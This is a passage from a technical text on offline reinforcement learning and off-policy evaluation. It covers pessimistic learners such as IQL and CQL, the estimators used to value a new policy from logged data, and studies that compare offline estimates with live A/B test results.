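IQL's advantage is clearest when no logged episode shows a complete solution. In one set of six simulated mazes, a walking robot must combine parts of different logged routes to reach its goal. IQL scored a total of 378 out of 600, compared with 304 for CQL, 164 for TD3+BC and 100 for plain imitation. On simpler movement tasks, IQL, CQL and TD3+BC had nearly equal totals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents IQL as evidence that offline learning can improve on logged behaviour without explicitly maximizing over unsupported actions. However, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*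 (2023) identifies five implementation changes that each cut IQL's total score by 14–17%, including setting τ too high.

Kostrikov and colleagues also had agents trained offline collect their own data in the mazes. After a million steps, IQL's total had risen from 370 to 474 and CQL's from 152 to 231, but CQL's score fell to zero in two mazes where it had previously had some success. A third method's total hardly changed. An agent's own data can help considerably, as in the tandem experiments, but the benefit depends on the algorithm.

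### How much must the log cover?

Without pessimism, a learner can choose badly if even one poor action has too few records, because that action might look like the best. A pessimistic learner gives such actions low values and so avoids them. Its guarantees, like OPAC's for whole-episode scores, therefore usually require only that the log cover what the best policy does, a condition called *partial coverage*. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists more than ten theoretical papers that rely on this condition.

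In the support example, the best policy always asks a question, while 9.8% of the records contain one, so the ratio of the policy's rate to the log's is about 10. A guarantee that covers every policy must also allow for one that always suggests reinstalling, for which the ratio is 500. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022), which studies agents that see only part of the state, derives an error bound that grows with the square root of the best policy's ratio. If the bound grew with the square root of the worst ratio instead, it would be about seven times as large for the same log.

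If the log lacks the best actions, the most a pessimistic learner can offer is a good policy among those that the log supports.

### The price of caution

When an agent's own actions produce the log, caution affects the next round of data as well as the current policy. If the team deploys the policy from the α = 0.1 column, the assistant will answer every such request directly. The next log will then contain no questions, so later training on it cannot show that asking works better. Even the correct policy, from the α = 0.01 column, produces a log with only one action. IQL keeps some variety because it reweights the logged actions, but an action with no records gets no weight in this round or any later one, unless the network generalizes to it by chance. Only deliberate exploration reliably adds missing actions to the log.

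A cautious learner also does worse when good behaviour is a small part of the log. Kumar and colleagues tested CQL and other methods on three movement tasks whose data combined a random policy and an expert. CQL scored between 91 and 111, on a scale where an expert scores about 100, and no other method scored above 53. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the mixture in two of these tasks and found that CQL's performance declined as the share of random data grew. The penalty pushes the policy toward common actions, which were mostly bad in those logs.

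### Good policies from wrong rewards

Caution can also make a useless reward appear to work. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained around 16,000 agents on standard benchmarks, using either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero for every action, a random reward for each action, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In one task, a simulated robot had to hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and better than imitation. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

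The explanation is that each episode stopped when the robot fell, so the log had no records of what came next. A pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that lead outside the data, so it learned to stay upright. In these logs, the episodes in which the robot stayed up longest also had the highest returns. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the log's coverage over the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". The agents in the tandem experiments had no such incentive.

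The effect disappears when staying within the data is not enough to do well. In a running task where all episodes had the same length, agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. Diverse data can also make a learner more dependent on an accurate reward. When the log for this task came from many different policies, agents with wrong rewards did worse than agents with true rewards, because there were more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones.

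This matters for anyone who builds a reward model or reads rewards from users' reactions. If a policy trained on the new reward beats the old policy, the reward may have contributed nothing. Li and colleagues recommend training on zero, random and reversed rewards as well. They measure how much the data alone help with the score

J* / (J* − J_wrong),

where J* is the best possible return and J_wrong is the lowest true return among the three wrong-reward policies. If J* is 100 and the lowest of the three is 80, the score is 5, and the true reward can add at most 20 points to that policy's return. If the lowest is 20, the score is only 1.25. In simulation, one can measure these returns by running the policies. A team with only a log has to estimate them or run a live test.

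The data can also favour bad behaviour, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may then fail. In a support log, for example, solved conversations may be short and unsolved ones long. If the log just stops when a problem is solved, a cautious learner could treat the solution as unfamiliar and prolong the conversation. The log should therefore mark a solved conversation as a finished episode with a known reward.

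### Choosing between language models

Companies can save money by sending easy requests to a small language model and hard ones to a large one. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses CQL to train a router for conversations of up to four turns with a fixed budget. The router's inputs are a numerical summary of the conversation and the remaining budget, and it chooses between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the router loses 5 points if the budget runs out.

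To create the data, Xu and colleagues took 10,000 opening requests from public collections, had both models answer at every turn, and used a language model to simulate the user. They then replayed each session under five budgets, which turned about 477,000 records into 2.38 million without further model calls. The replay was valid because the budget doesn't affect the models' answers or the simulated user's messages.

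The last policy in the table subtracts a penalty for cost when it chooses a model. Costs are in units based on the number of tokens.

| Policy | Average cost | Sessions that ran out of budget | Share sent to the large model | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 914 | 0.1% | 0% | −2.94 |
| Always the large model | 5,146 | 70.9% | 100% | −4.16 |
| Imitation of the data | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% | −3.65 |
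| CQL | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% | −3.44 |
| CQL with a strong cost penalty | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% | −2.95 |

CQL did better than imitation on every measure, but always using the small model gave a slightly higher return than any version of CQL in the comparison. As the cost penalty grew, the router came to use the small model for almost everything.

The returns are doubtful. Under the stated reward, a return can be negative only if the budget runs out, yet the small model almost never ran out and still got −2.94. This may be because Xu and colleagues added up rewards along the logged conversations rather than the conversations each router would have produced. They have not yet tested the router on live users.

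Their data also avoided the main difficulty of learning from a log shaped by the router's own choices, because both models answered every request and each action made up exactly half of the records. A router in production would normally record only the reply of the model it chose. If it had sent nearly all short requests to the small model, CQL's penalty would lower the large model's estimated value for short requests, even if the large model was better at them. The new router would then tend to send short requests to the small model too, and its log would again contain few large-model replies to them.

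## Estimating a new policy's value from the log

Training tends to favour overestimated actions, so a learner's own estimates are a poor guide to how the new policy would perform, and a team needs a separate estimate before deployment. *Off-policy evaluation* produces one from a log collected under a different policy. *Bias* is the estimate's average error over many hypothetical logs collected in the same way, and more data may not reduce it. *Variance* measures how much the estimate would change from one such log to the next. The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of this random error.

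### Four estimates of "always ask"

The support assistant's log holds 1,000 requests. The assistant asked a question on 100 of them, each time with a propensity of 0.1, and resolved 80 of those.

*Reward prediction* needs no propensities. One fits a model r̂(x, a) of the reward for action a in context x, then averages its predictions for the actions that the target policy π would take in the logged contexts:

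V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a).

The estimate usually has low variance, but it is only as accurate as the model. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, note that the estimate's bias may persist however large the log grows, for example when a linear model is fitted to a nonlinear relationship. Errors are a particular risk for rare actions. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, point out that a model trained on a million records of one action and a hundred of another will fit the common action at the expense of the rare one. Suppose the support team's model pulls the rate for questions towards the rate for direct answers, which are far more common, and predicts 0.70. Reward prediction then estimates the value of "always ask" as 0.70.

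*Importance weighting*, also known as inverse propensity scoring, needs correct propensities instead of a correct reward model:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance weight. Each question has a weight of 10 and each direct answer a weight of 0, so the estimate is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.80. It is right on average if the propensities are correct and the log covers the target policy's actions. Its standard error is about 0.086, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97.

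Agarwal and Kakade split the variance into two parts:

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · [ E(w²σ²) + Var(w·v) ],

where v is the expected reward of the logged action and σ² is the variance of its reward. In the example, the first part is 1.6 and comes from luck in which questions worked. The second is 5.76 and comes mostly from luck in how many questions the assistant happened to ask. If it had asked 110 instead of 100 and resolved 88, the success rate would still be 80%, but the estimate would be 0.88. With 130 questions and 104 successes, it would be an impossible 1.04.

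The *self-normalised* version avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

For "always ask", the self-normalised estimate is the success rate of the logged questions, 80/100 = 0.80. The second part of the variance disappears, and the standard error falls to about 0.04. The method adds a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. It can also hide a gap in coverage. For the earlier policy that would pass 20% of requests to a human, importance weighting gave 0.48, while the true value was 0.66. Self-normalising gives 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60, which assumes that humans would do exactly as well as the assistant.

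The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the reward model and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The model predicts 70 successes among the 100 questions, and the log shows 80. With a weight of 10, the 10 extra successes add 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.10, so the estimate is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80.

| Estimator | What has to be right | Estimate | Standard error |
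|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | The reward model | 0.70 | Depends on the model, and leaves out its bias |
| Importance weighting | Propensities and coverage | 0.80 | 0.086 |
| Self-normalised weighting | Propensities and coverage | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Doubly robust | Coverage, and either the propensities or the reward model | 0.80 | 0.041 |

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. If the log wrongly recorded a propensity of 0.2 for every question, importance weighting would give 0.40. The doubly robust estimate would be 0.75 with the poor reward model and 0.80 with one that correctly predicts 0.80. Even a mediocre model reduces the variance, because the weights multiply only its errors. But the weights stay the same, and *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) points out that the doubly robust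 method does not address the variance they introduce. In the example, the variance of 1.6 from luck in which questions worked remains.

The reward model should not be trained on the same records used to correct it. If it memorized every logged reward, there would be no errors to correct, and the doubly robust estimate would depend only on the model's predictions. Agarwal and Kakade recommend splitting the log in half, training a model on each half, using each model to evaluate the policy on the other half, and averaging the two results.

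The confidence interval above also assumes that the estimate's random error follows a bell curve. Agarwal and Kakade give a bound that doesn't need this assumption. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error of importance weighting is, with 95% probability, at most

w_max · √( ln(40) / (2n) ),

where w_max is the largest possible weight. For "always ask" this is 0.43, compared with 0.17 under the bell curve. A sharper bound that uses the variance gives about 0.26.

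### Trading variance for bias

Many estimators reduce variance by limiting large weights. The simplest puts a cap on them. With a cap of 5, the importance-weighted estimate for "always ask" has half the standard error, but the estimate is also halved, to 0.40. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, list several smoother alternatives and propose one of their own:

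V̂ = (1/λ) · ln[ (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢ rᵢ) ], with λ below 0.

Very large weighted rewards contribute almost nothing to this sum. Behnamnia and colleagues tested the formula on simulated numbers with a true mean of 1 and occasional extreme values. With 100 numbers and λ = −0.1, the formula's mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 1.32 for the plain average. Its bias was 0.16 and did not shrink when they used 10,000 numbers.

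The same setting would be a poor choice for the support assistant. With λ = −0.1, the formula estimates the value of "always ask" at 0.52, just below the old policy's 0.53, while λ = −0.01 gives 0.76. Limiting the weights helps when a few extreme records dominate the estimate, but here every question has the same weight, so the limit removes real successes.

### Long episodes

When an episode has several decisions, its importance weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a log contains ten-step conversations in which the assistant chose between two actions with equal probability at each step. A target policy that follows one fixed sequence of ten actions matches one episode in 1,024 on average, and each matching episode has a weight of 1,024. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 38% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero. If the target policy's true return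 is 8, one match gives an estimate of about 8.2 and two matches give 16.4. Self-normalising would correct the scale, but the estimate would still depend on only one or two conversations.

*Per-step weighting* uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. It multiplies each reward only by the weights of the actions up to that point:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ · (wᵢ,₀ · wᵢ,₁ · … · wᵢ,ₜ) · rᵢ,ₜ.

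In the log of 1,000 conversations, roughly 500 now provide evidence about the first reward and 125 about the third, but still only around one about the tenth. The method therefore helps when rewards arrive throughout the episode, but makes no difference if the only reward comes at the end, as when a user reports whether the problem is solved.

*State-distribution weighting* goes further by combining episodes that reached the same state along different routes. It weights a row at step t by

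[ dₜ^π(s) · π(a | s) ] / [ dₜ^μ(s) · μ(a | s) ],

where μ is the logging policy, and dₜ^π(s) and dₜ^μ(s) are the probabilities that each policy is in state s at that step. One can count how often the log visits each state. To find where the target policy would go, one estimates the transition probabilities from the log and works forward from the starting states:

dₜ₊₁^π(s′) = Σₛ dₜ^π(s) Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

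*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out this calculation as an algorithm.

Suppose every request starts out unclear, a question makes it clear with probability 0.7, and a direct answer never does. A policy that asks a question on each of the first three turns clarifies 91% of requests by the end of the second turn. The old assistant asked only 10% of the time, so it clarifies about 13.5% by then. A logged third-turn question, asked when the request is already clear, therefore gets a weight of (0.91 / 0.135) × 10, or about 67. Whole-episode weighting can use only conversations with three questions in a row, which make up one in 1,000, and gives each of those conversations a weight of 1,000.

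The method depends on the state including everything that affects what happens next. If a second question works less well because it annoys users, the state "unclear" is incomplete, and the calculation will overestimate the value of repeated questions. Pooling would also mix situations that lead to different results in Jajoo's example of identical-looking corridors.

Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, show what determines the error when there are few enough states to count. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is

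Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ^π(s, a) · √( Var[V(s′)] / nₜ(s, a) ).

Here dₜ^π(s, a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, nₜ(s, a) is the number of records of that state and action at step t, and Var[V(s′)] is the variance of the next state's value. More records help most for state-action pairs that the target policy visits often and where the next state's value varies widely. In the worst case, the main term grows as H^1.5 for H steps if the rarest state-action pair stays equally common. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps then makes the term 2.8 times as large. With two equally likely actions per step, the same doubling would cut the share of episodes that match a fixed sequence of actions from one in 1,024 to about one in a million.

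### Fitted Q-evaluation and simulated rollouts

*Fitted Q-evaluation* extends reward prediction to sequences. It repeatedly fits a function Q(s, a) to the targets

r + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′)

and then averages Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) over the starting states. The update resembles Q-learning, but it averages over the target policy's next actions instead of taking the maximum, so it avoids that source of overestimates. It needs no propensities and has no weights that could explode. In return, the function must be flexible enough to represent the target policy's values and must generalize correctly to rare actions. Errors also add up over the steps, as in Q-learning.

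The method also does not correct for lucky outcomes in the log that the training algorithm has already exploited. On the previous section's log, it would again estimate the value of always suggesting a reinstall as 1.00 instead of 0.40.

*Simulated rollouts* involve fitting a model of the whole environment (its transition probabilities and rewards), running the target policy in it many times, and averaging the returns. If the model consists only of counts from the log, the result matches the forward calculation above, apart from simulation noise. A neural network or a language model simulating the user can cover far more situations, but a policy may then get high returns because of the simulator's mistakes. Confidence intervals should account for this error. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to construct them for estimates that combine real and simulated data.

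Rollouts can evaluate an agent that keeps learning after deployment, whereas the other methods generally assume a fixed target policy. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each action's reward distribution from the log, runs the learning algorithm in the resulting simulator, and measures how much the algorithm's average reward changes when the estimated distributions shift slightly. It combines this sensitivity with the uncertainty of the estimates to get a confidence interval.

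One test of the method used a simulator built from a randomized trial in Uganda that had compared three payments for completing phone surveys. The learning algorithm was Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with its current probability of being the best. With 250 logged records, the method's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The intervals from importance weighting, the doubly robust estimator and the other alternatives contained it much less often. So far, the method covers only problems without context or sequences, and it requires a logging policy that kept exploring every action.

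### When earlier results shaped later records

Ordinary confidence intervals assume independent records. When an agent generates its own log, each version of the agent learns from earlier results, so those results influence which actions appear later.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem with a two-stage design. Suppose the support assistant can word a question in two ways, and each resolves 60% of requests on average. The first version uses each wording on 500 requests. The next version handles another 1,000 requests, using whichever wording did better on 900 of them and the other on 100. If a wording got lucky at first and resolved 64%, the 900 later requests will pull its overall rate down to about 61.4%. If it got unlucky and resolved 56%, it gets only 100 more requests, and its rate recovers only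 to about 56.7%. The average of the two is about 59%, below the true 60%, so the simple success rate is biased downwards even though both wordings are equally good and nobody selected the results.

Importance weighting removes this bias if it uses the propensity that applied when the assistant made each choice. But the size of the estimate's random error depends on early luck. In the second stage, a wording's weight is about 1.1 if it did well at first and 10 if it did badly. In Hadad and colleagues' example, where the average outcome is zero, the standard error is about twice as large in the unlucky case. The errors follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, so an interval based on a single bell curve may contain the true value less often than intended.

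*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) considers a similar two-stage design with equally good actions. There, dividing by an action's own number of records restores the bell curve if the first stage is a vanishing share of the data, but not if it is half. Retraining once in the middle of a log can therefore be worse for the confidence interval than retraining once near the start.

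Hadad and colleagues' solution is a second set of weights. If Γₜ is the doubly robust score of record t, the estimate is

V̂ = Σₜ hₜ Γₜ / Σₜ hₜ.

The simplest choice of hₜ for estimating the value of one action is √eₜ, where eₜ is the probability of that action at time t. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, so this choice gives every record about the same influence on the variance, regardless of what happened early on. The propensities must be known, and they may shrink over time but not too fast. The method also requires that either the reward model become accurate or the propensities stabilize, and it assumes that users stay the same throughout.

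In simulations with three actions and up to 100,000 records, the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage, even when the worst action had only about 50 records. Intervals around the simple average were badly wrong when the actions were equally or almost equally good. But the simple average was often closer to the truth than the weighted average, so the extra weights mainly improve the interval.

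Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends such intervals to policies that depend on context, but still requires some exploration throughout. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) warns that a reward model may never converge while the logging policy keeps changing. Its intervals rely on stable propensities instead of a reward model. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports interval widths and errors up to 50% smaller, with the largest reductions for quantities the original experiment was not designed to measure.

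A team that updates its agent in rounds can take the simpler approach of using records from only one round. The agent's policy is fixed within a round, so these records support an ordinary confidence interval for the value of a target policy, provided the team chose that policy without using those records. The team gives up the evidence from all other rounds.

For sequences of decisions, Madhow and colleagues prove that the error formula above holds even when each episode's policy depends on all earlier episodes. The error depends on how many records of each state and action the log actually contains, so good exploration on average is not enough. They show this with a logging process that explores well half the time and badly otherwise, for which any estimator can be wrong by more than half a point with probability above one quarter.

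They also compared logs from a learning agent with "shadow" logs, made by rerunning the same sequence of policies on fresh episodes. Over 10,000 repetitions, estimates from the two kinds of logs had errors of about the same size. The learning agent's logs seemed to produce slightly low estimates, but the evidence was weak. At least in this setting, dependence between records was a much smaller problem than thin coverage.

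Researchers often leave these properties untested. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies of experiments that adapt to their own results. Among studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 measured statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but only 8 of 35 measured bias, and 5 of 12 checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true value.

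### Logs from deterministic versions

Reweighting can't evaluate actions that a deterministic version didn't choose. Other sources of variation can sometimes replace the missing randomness, but each requires an assumption.

One source is the succession of versions. If the assistant answered a certain kind of request directly on Monday and asked a question on Tuesday, with equal traffic on both days, Strehl and colleagues treat the log as if one policy had chosen between the two at random with probability one half. They estimate each action's frequency π̂ over the whole log and calculate

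V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ rᵢ · 1[h(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / max(π̂(aᵢ | xᵢ), τ),

where h is the new policy, 1[…] is 1 if it agrees with the logged action and 0 otherwise, and τ is a floor that prevents huge weights. With an accurate π̂ and rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate is on average no higher than the true value, because the floor only reduces the weight of rare actions. An action with a frequency of 0.02 and a floor of 0.05 gets 40% of its proper credit.

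The method assumes that Monday's and Tuesday's users are alike. It also assumes that the versions did not depend on the data used for evaluation, which is false when Tuesday's version learned from Monday's results. Strehl and colleagues call evaluating policies on their own training data an important open problem.

For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses the randomness of clicks. Even when the system always shows the same list, users may click on any item in it. The estimator weights the reward that follows a click by

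(probability of a click on the item under the new policy) / (the same probability under the old policy).

If moving a product up the list would raise its click probability from 0.20 to 0.48, each purchase after a click on it gets a weight of 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy could also have been clicked under the old one, and if the value of a click does not depend on the other items in the list. The click probabilities must also be correct, including those for lists that nobody has seen.

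In simulations with fully deterministic logs, the method had lower error than three standard estimators, even when the value of a click did depend on the other items. Another test used real viewing records from the video app Kuaishou, but the researchers constructed the clicks from those records plus noise. The method again did best, though some bias remained. The method would suit a support assistant that shows a list of possible solutions, but not one that gives a single answer.

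*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) uses data from other domains, such as other hospitals, countries or groups of users. The method groups similar domains, for instance by average reward. It starts from a reward model for the target domain and corrects it with weighted prediction errors from the whole group. Suppose the assistant never asks questions in one country, and the model predicts that asking them would resolve 60% of billing requests there. If the true rate in similar countries is 10 points above the model's prediction, the corrected estimate is 70%.

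The method requires that at least one domain in the group has tried each action the new policy would take, and that prediction errors in the other domains match those in the target domain. In tests on a public recommendation dataset, it did better than existing methods, particularly when the target domain had little data and many untried actions. A company that runs the same deterministic policy in every country can't use data from one country to fill gaps in another, because the same actions are missing everywhere.

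### Warning signs that should stop a decision

The following checks can rule out an estimate, but passing them does not show that the estimate would match a live test, or that users who always get questions would react like users who rarely got them.

*A few records can dominate the estimate.* For the policy that always suggests reinstalling, the effective sample size is 2. The usual formula for the self-normalised standard error gives zero because both attempts succeeded, so the estimate of 1.00 appears to have no uncertainty. If removing a few heavily weighted records would reverse the decision, the log doesn't contain enough evidence to support it.

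*The average weight is far from 1.* For "always ask", the average should lie between about 0.81 and 1.19 in 95% of logs with 1,000 records. If it falls outside this range, the team should find out why before looking at the rewards.

The doubly robust correction of 0.10 is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the estimators. More likely, either the reward model is wrong about questions or the propensities are wrong. The team should find out which rather than pick the more attractive figure.

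*The result depends on an arbitrary setting, the cap on the weights.* "Always ask" scores 0.80 with no cap and 0.40 with a cap of 5, while the old policy scores 0.53. Without a reason to prefer one setting, we can't tell from the estimate which policy is better.

A new policy fails this check if the interval for its improvement over the old policy includes zero. The improvement is the difference between the two policies' estimated values on the same records. With self-normalised weights, "always ask" improves on the old policy by 27 percentage points, give or take about 8, so it passes.

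When a team picks the policy with the highest estimated value from many candidates, that estimate tends to be too high. If 20 policies all have a true value of 0.53 and independent estimates with a standard error of 0.04, the highest estimate will average about 0.60. The team therefore needs to estimate the chosen policy's value again, using records it did not use for training or selection. If too few such records remain, it should collect more data before replacing the old policy.

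## How well offline estimates have matched live results

The warning signs in the previous section can rule out an estimate, but they don't show how often the remaining estimates are right. To measure that, researchers have compared estimates with results from live tests, from simulators and from users who rated randomly chosen items.

### What counts as a match

Offline estimates can match live results by being close to the true values, by ranking several policies correctly, or by leading to the right launch decision. Suppose the old support assistant resolves 53% of requests, which the team can read directly from the log, and two candidates would resolve 56% and 60%. An estimator that gives 46% and 50% ranks the candidates correctly but puts both below the old assistant. An estimator that gives 59% and 57% is only 3 points off each time and correctly puts both above the old assistant, but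 it would lead the team to launch the weaker candidate.

To check whether offline estimates put policies in the right order, researchers mostly use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With few policies, a high correlation is weak evidence because it can easily occur by chance. For example, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) compares estimators with a six-week live test of four ways to shuffle a playlist. Four policies have only 24 possible orders, so a random guess gets the order exactly right about 4% of the time.

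The two figures that matter for launch decisions are *precision*, the share of recommended changes that turn out to be improvements, and the *false-negative rate*, the share of real improvements that the offline estimate misses.

### Criteo's 39 live tests

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, reanalyzed 39 A/B tests at Criteo, which together covered a few hundred billion recommendations. Each test had compared a new policy with the one in production. Using only the production group's records, they estimated how much the new policy would change a click-based measure, then compared that estimate with the change in the live test.

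Each action was a ranked list of products, so there were a huge number of possible actions and the importance weights varied widely. In one test that the researchers examined closely, they wanted to detect a 1% change. Keeping the variance low enough required capping the weights below about 100, but guaranteeing a low enough bias required a cap above 10²³. They chose 100. They left out uncapped weighting because its confidence intervals would always have been too wide to support a decision. An uncapped doubly robust estimator would have done little better, because with roughly one click per thousand displays, even a perfect model of the click rate explains very little of the variation in clicks and so hardly reduces the variance.

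The four methods they compared differ in how they make up for the weight that the cap removes.

| Correction for the cap | Correlation with live change | Precision | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One for each group of similar situations | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| One for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The cap removes reward only from actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one, so without a correction, new policies always look worse than they are. Self-normalising corrects the estimate for the whole log by assuming that the removed part would have earned as much as the rest.

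Gilotte and colleagues show how this can fail. Registered customers are a tenth of the traffic and bring in 10 units each under the old policy, while everyone else brings in 1. The new policy raises the figure for registered customers to 12, which lifts the overall average from 1.9 to 2.1. But it also changes their recommendations, so the cap removes 30% of their weight and nothing from the others. The estimate is

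(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8,

which makes the improvement look like a loss. Correcting within each group gives 2.1. Several of the real tests contained changes of this sort.

Even with the best method, 44% of the changes that the offline estimate favoured showed no detectable improvement in the live test. Some of these may have been real improvements that were too small to detect. The estimates are not accurate enough to justify launching a change without a live test, but they are good enough for deciding what to test, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement may never be tested at all. The conditions were also favourable, since the log came from the same weeks as the live test and users had no time to change.

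Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, were more optimistic about evaluating Spotify's playlist recommendations offline. After correcting for bias in the logged data, they found that offline results correlated well with A/B tests, contrary to much earlier work. They expected offline evaluation to identify the best candidates for live testing with high probability. Both studies are now dated because they describe the recommenders and estimators of the late 2010s.

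### Which offline metrics predict live results?

Many teams hold back part of the log and measure how well a new model predicts what users did there, rather than estimating the policy's value. The link between this score and live results has to be measured, and it can differ from one product to the next.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, measured how well offline metrics predicted live results at the online retailer OTTO. To avoid training and running many separate models, they trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, five random groups of users each got a different balance, with about 5.3 million impressions per group.

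The two offline metrics were *recall*, the share of held-out clicks whose product was among the model's top 20 suggestions, and *order density*, the share of those clicks that led to an order. A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate and a 0.2% decrease in the share of live clicks that led to a purchase. A 1% increase in order density went with an increase in that share, but the estimate was much less precise, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. The product of the two metrics predicted units sold. OTTO sold more by giving up some order density for recall.

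The interval for clicks is narrow, from 0.87% to 0.93%, because it is based on 26.5 million impressions, but it covers only five versions of one model. It is strong evidence about the setting that varied between those versions, but it doesn't establish whether recall would also correctly rank two models built differently.

A test at Spotify suggests that offline scores might not predict live results. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) compares the production model for personalised playlists with a variant of the same size, trained to keep its description of a track separate from its description of the user and the listening session. The two models scored about the same on held-out data. But in a live test with millions of users, the variant increased streams by 0.75% and listening time by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. These gains are of the same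 order as those from the last complete rebuild of the ranker, so a team that relied on the offline scores could have missed one of its larger improvements.

### A market in which coverage decides the ranking

In a simulator, researchers can measure each policy's true value by running it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does this for a firm that offers each of 40 successive customers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers compare each offer with the average of the discounts so far, so generous discounts raise their expectations and reduce later sales.

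The task was to rank six policies: no discount, a 5% discount, a 10% discount, random discounts, a short-sighted rule that maximizes the immediate margin, and a policy trained with CQL. No discount was the best, worth 3.95, and the short-sighted rule was the worst, worth 3.61. The three kinds of log, with 500 episodes each, came from random discounts, the short-sighted rule with some exploration, and a mixture of seven past policies. The table gives the average rank correlation over ten repetitions and, in brackets, the value lost by choosing the top-ranked policy.

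| Estimator | Random discounts | Short-sighted rule | Past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | −0.04 (0.21) | −0.33 (0.25) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| Doubly robust | 0.05 (0.18) | −0.17 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.07) |
| Per-step weighting | −0.30 (0.27) | −0.65 (0.33) | 0.03 (0.27) |

Picking one of the six policies at random would lose 0.20 on average. With the first two logs, the estimators did about as well as a random pick or worse.

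The estimates from the random-discount log failed even though it contains plenty of examples of every action. The log lacks customers who expect no discount, because random discounts soon raise everyone's expectations. Under the no-discount policy, expectations are lower than 99% of those in the log for 75% of the time. Fitted Q-evaluation had to extrapolate to these low expectations and undervalued the best policy by 0.23, which was enough to spoil the ranking because all six values lie within 0.34 of each other. Per-step weighting failed because its effective sample size was about two episodes out of 500 for most of the candidates.

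The past policies had led customers to expect many different discounts, so their log covered the missing states. The comparison somewhat favors that log, though, because four of the six candidates closely resembled policies that had generated some of its data.

The survey cites two broader benchmark studies, which introduced the Caltech benchmark (Voloshin and colleagues, 2021) and DOPE (Fu and colleagues, 2021). Both link an estimator's reliability to coverage, as the pricing simulation does, and neither found one that was best throughout.

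### Ranking language-model agents

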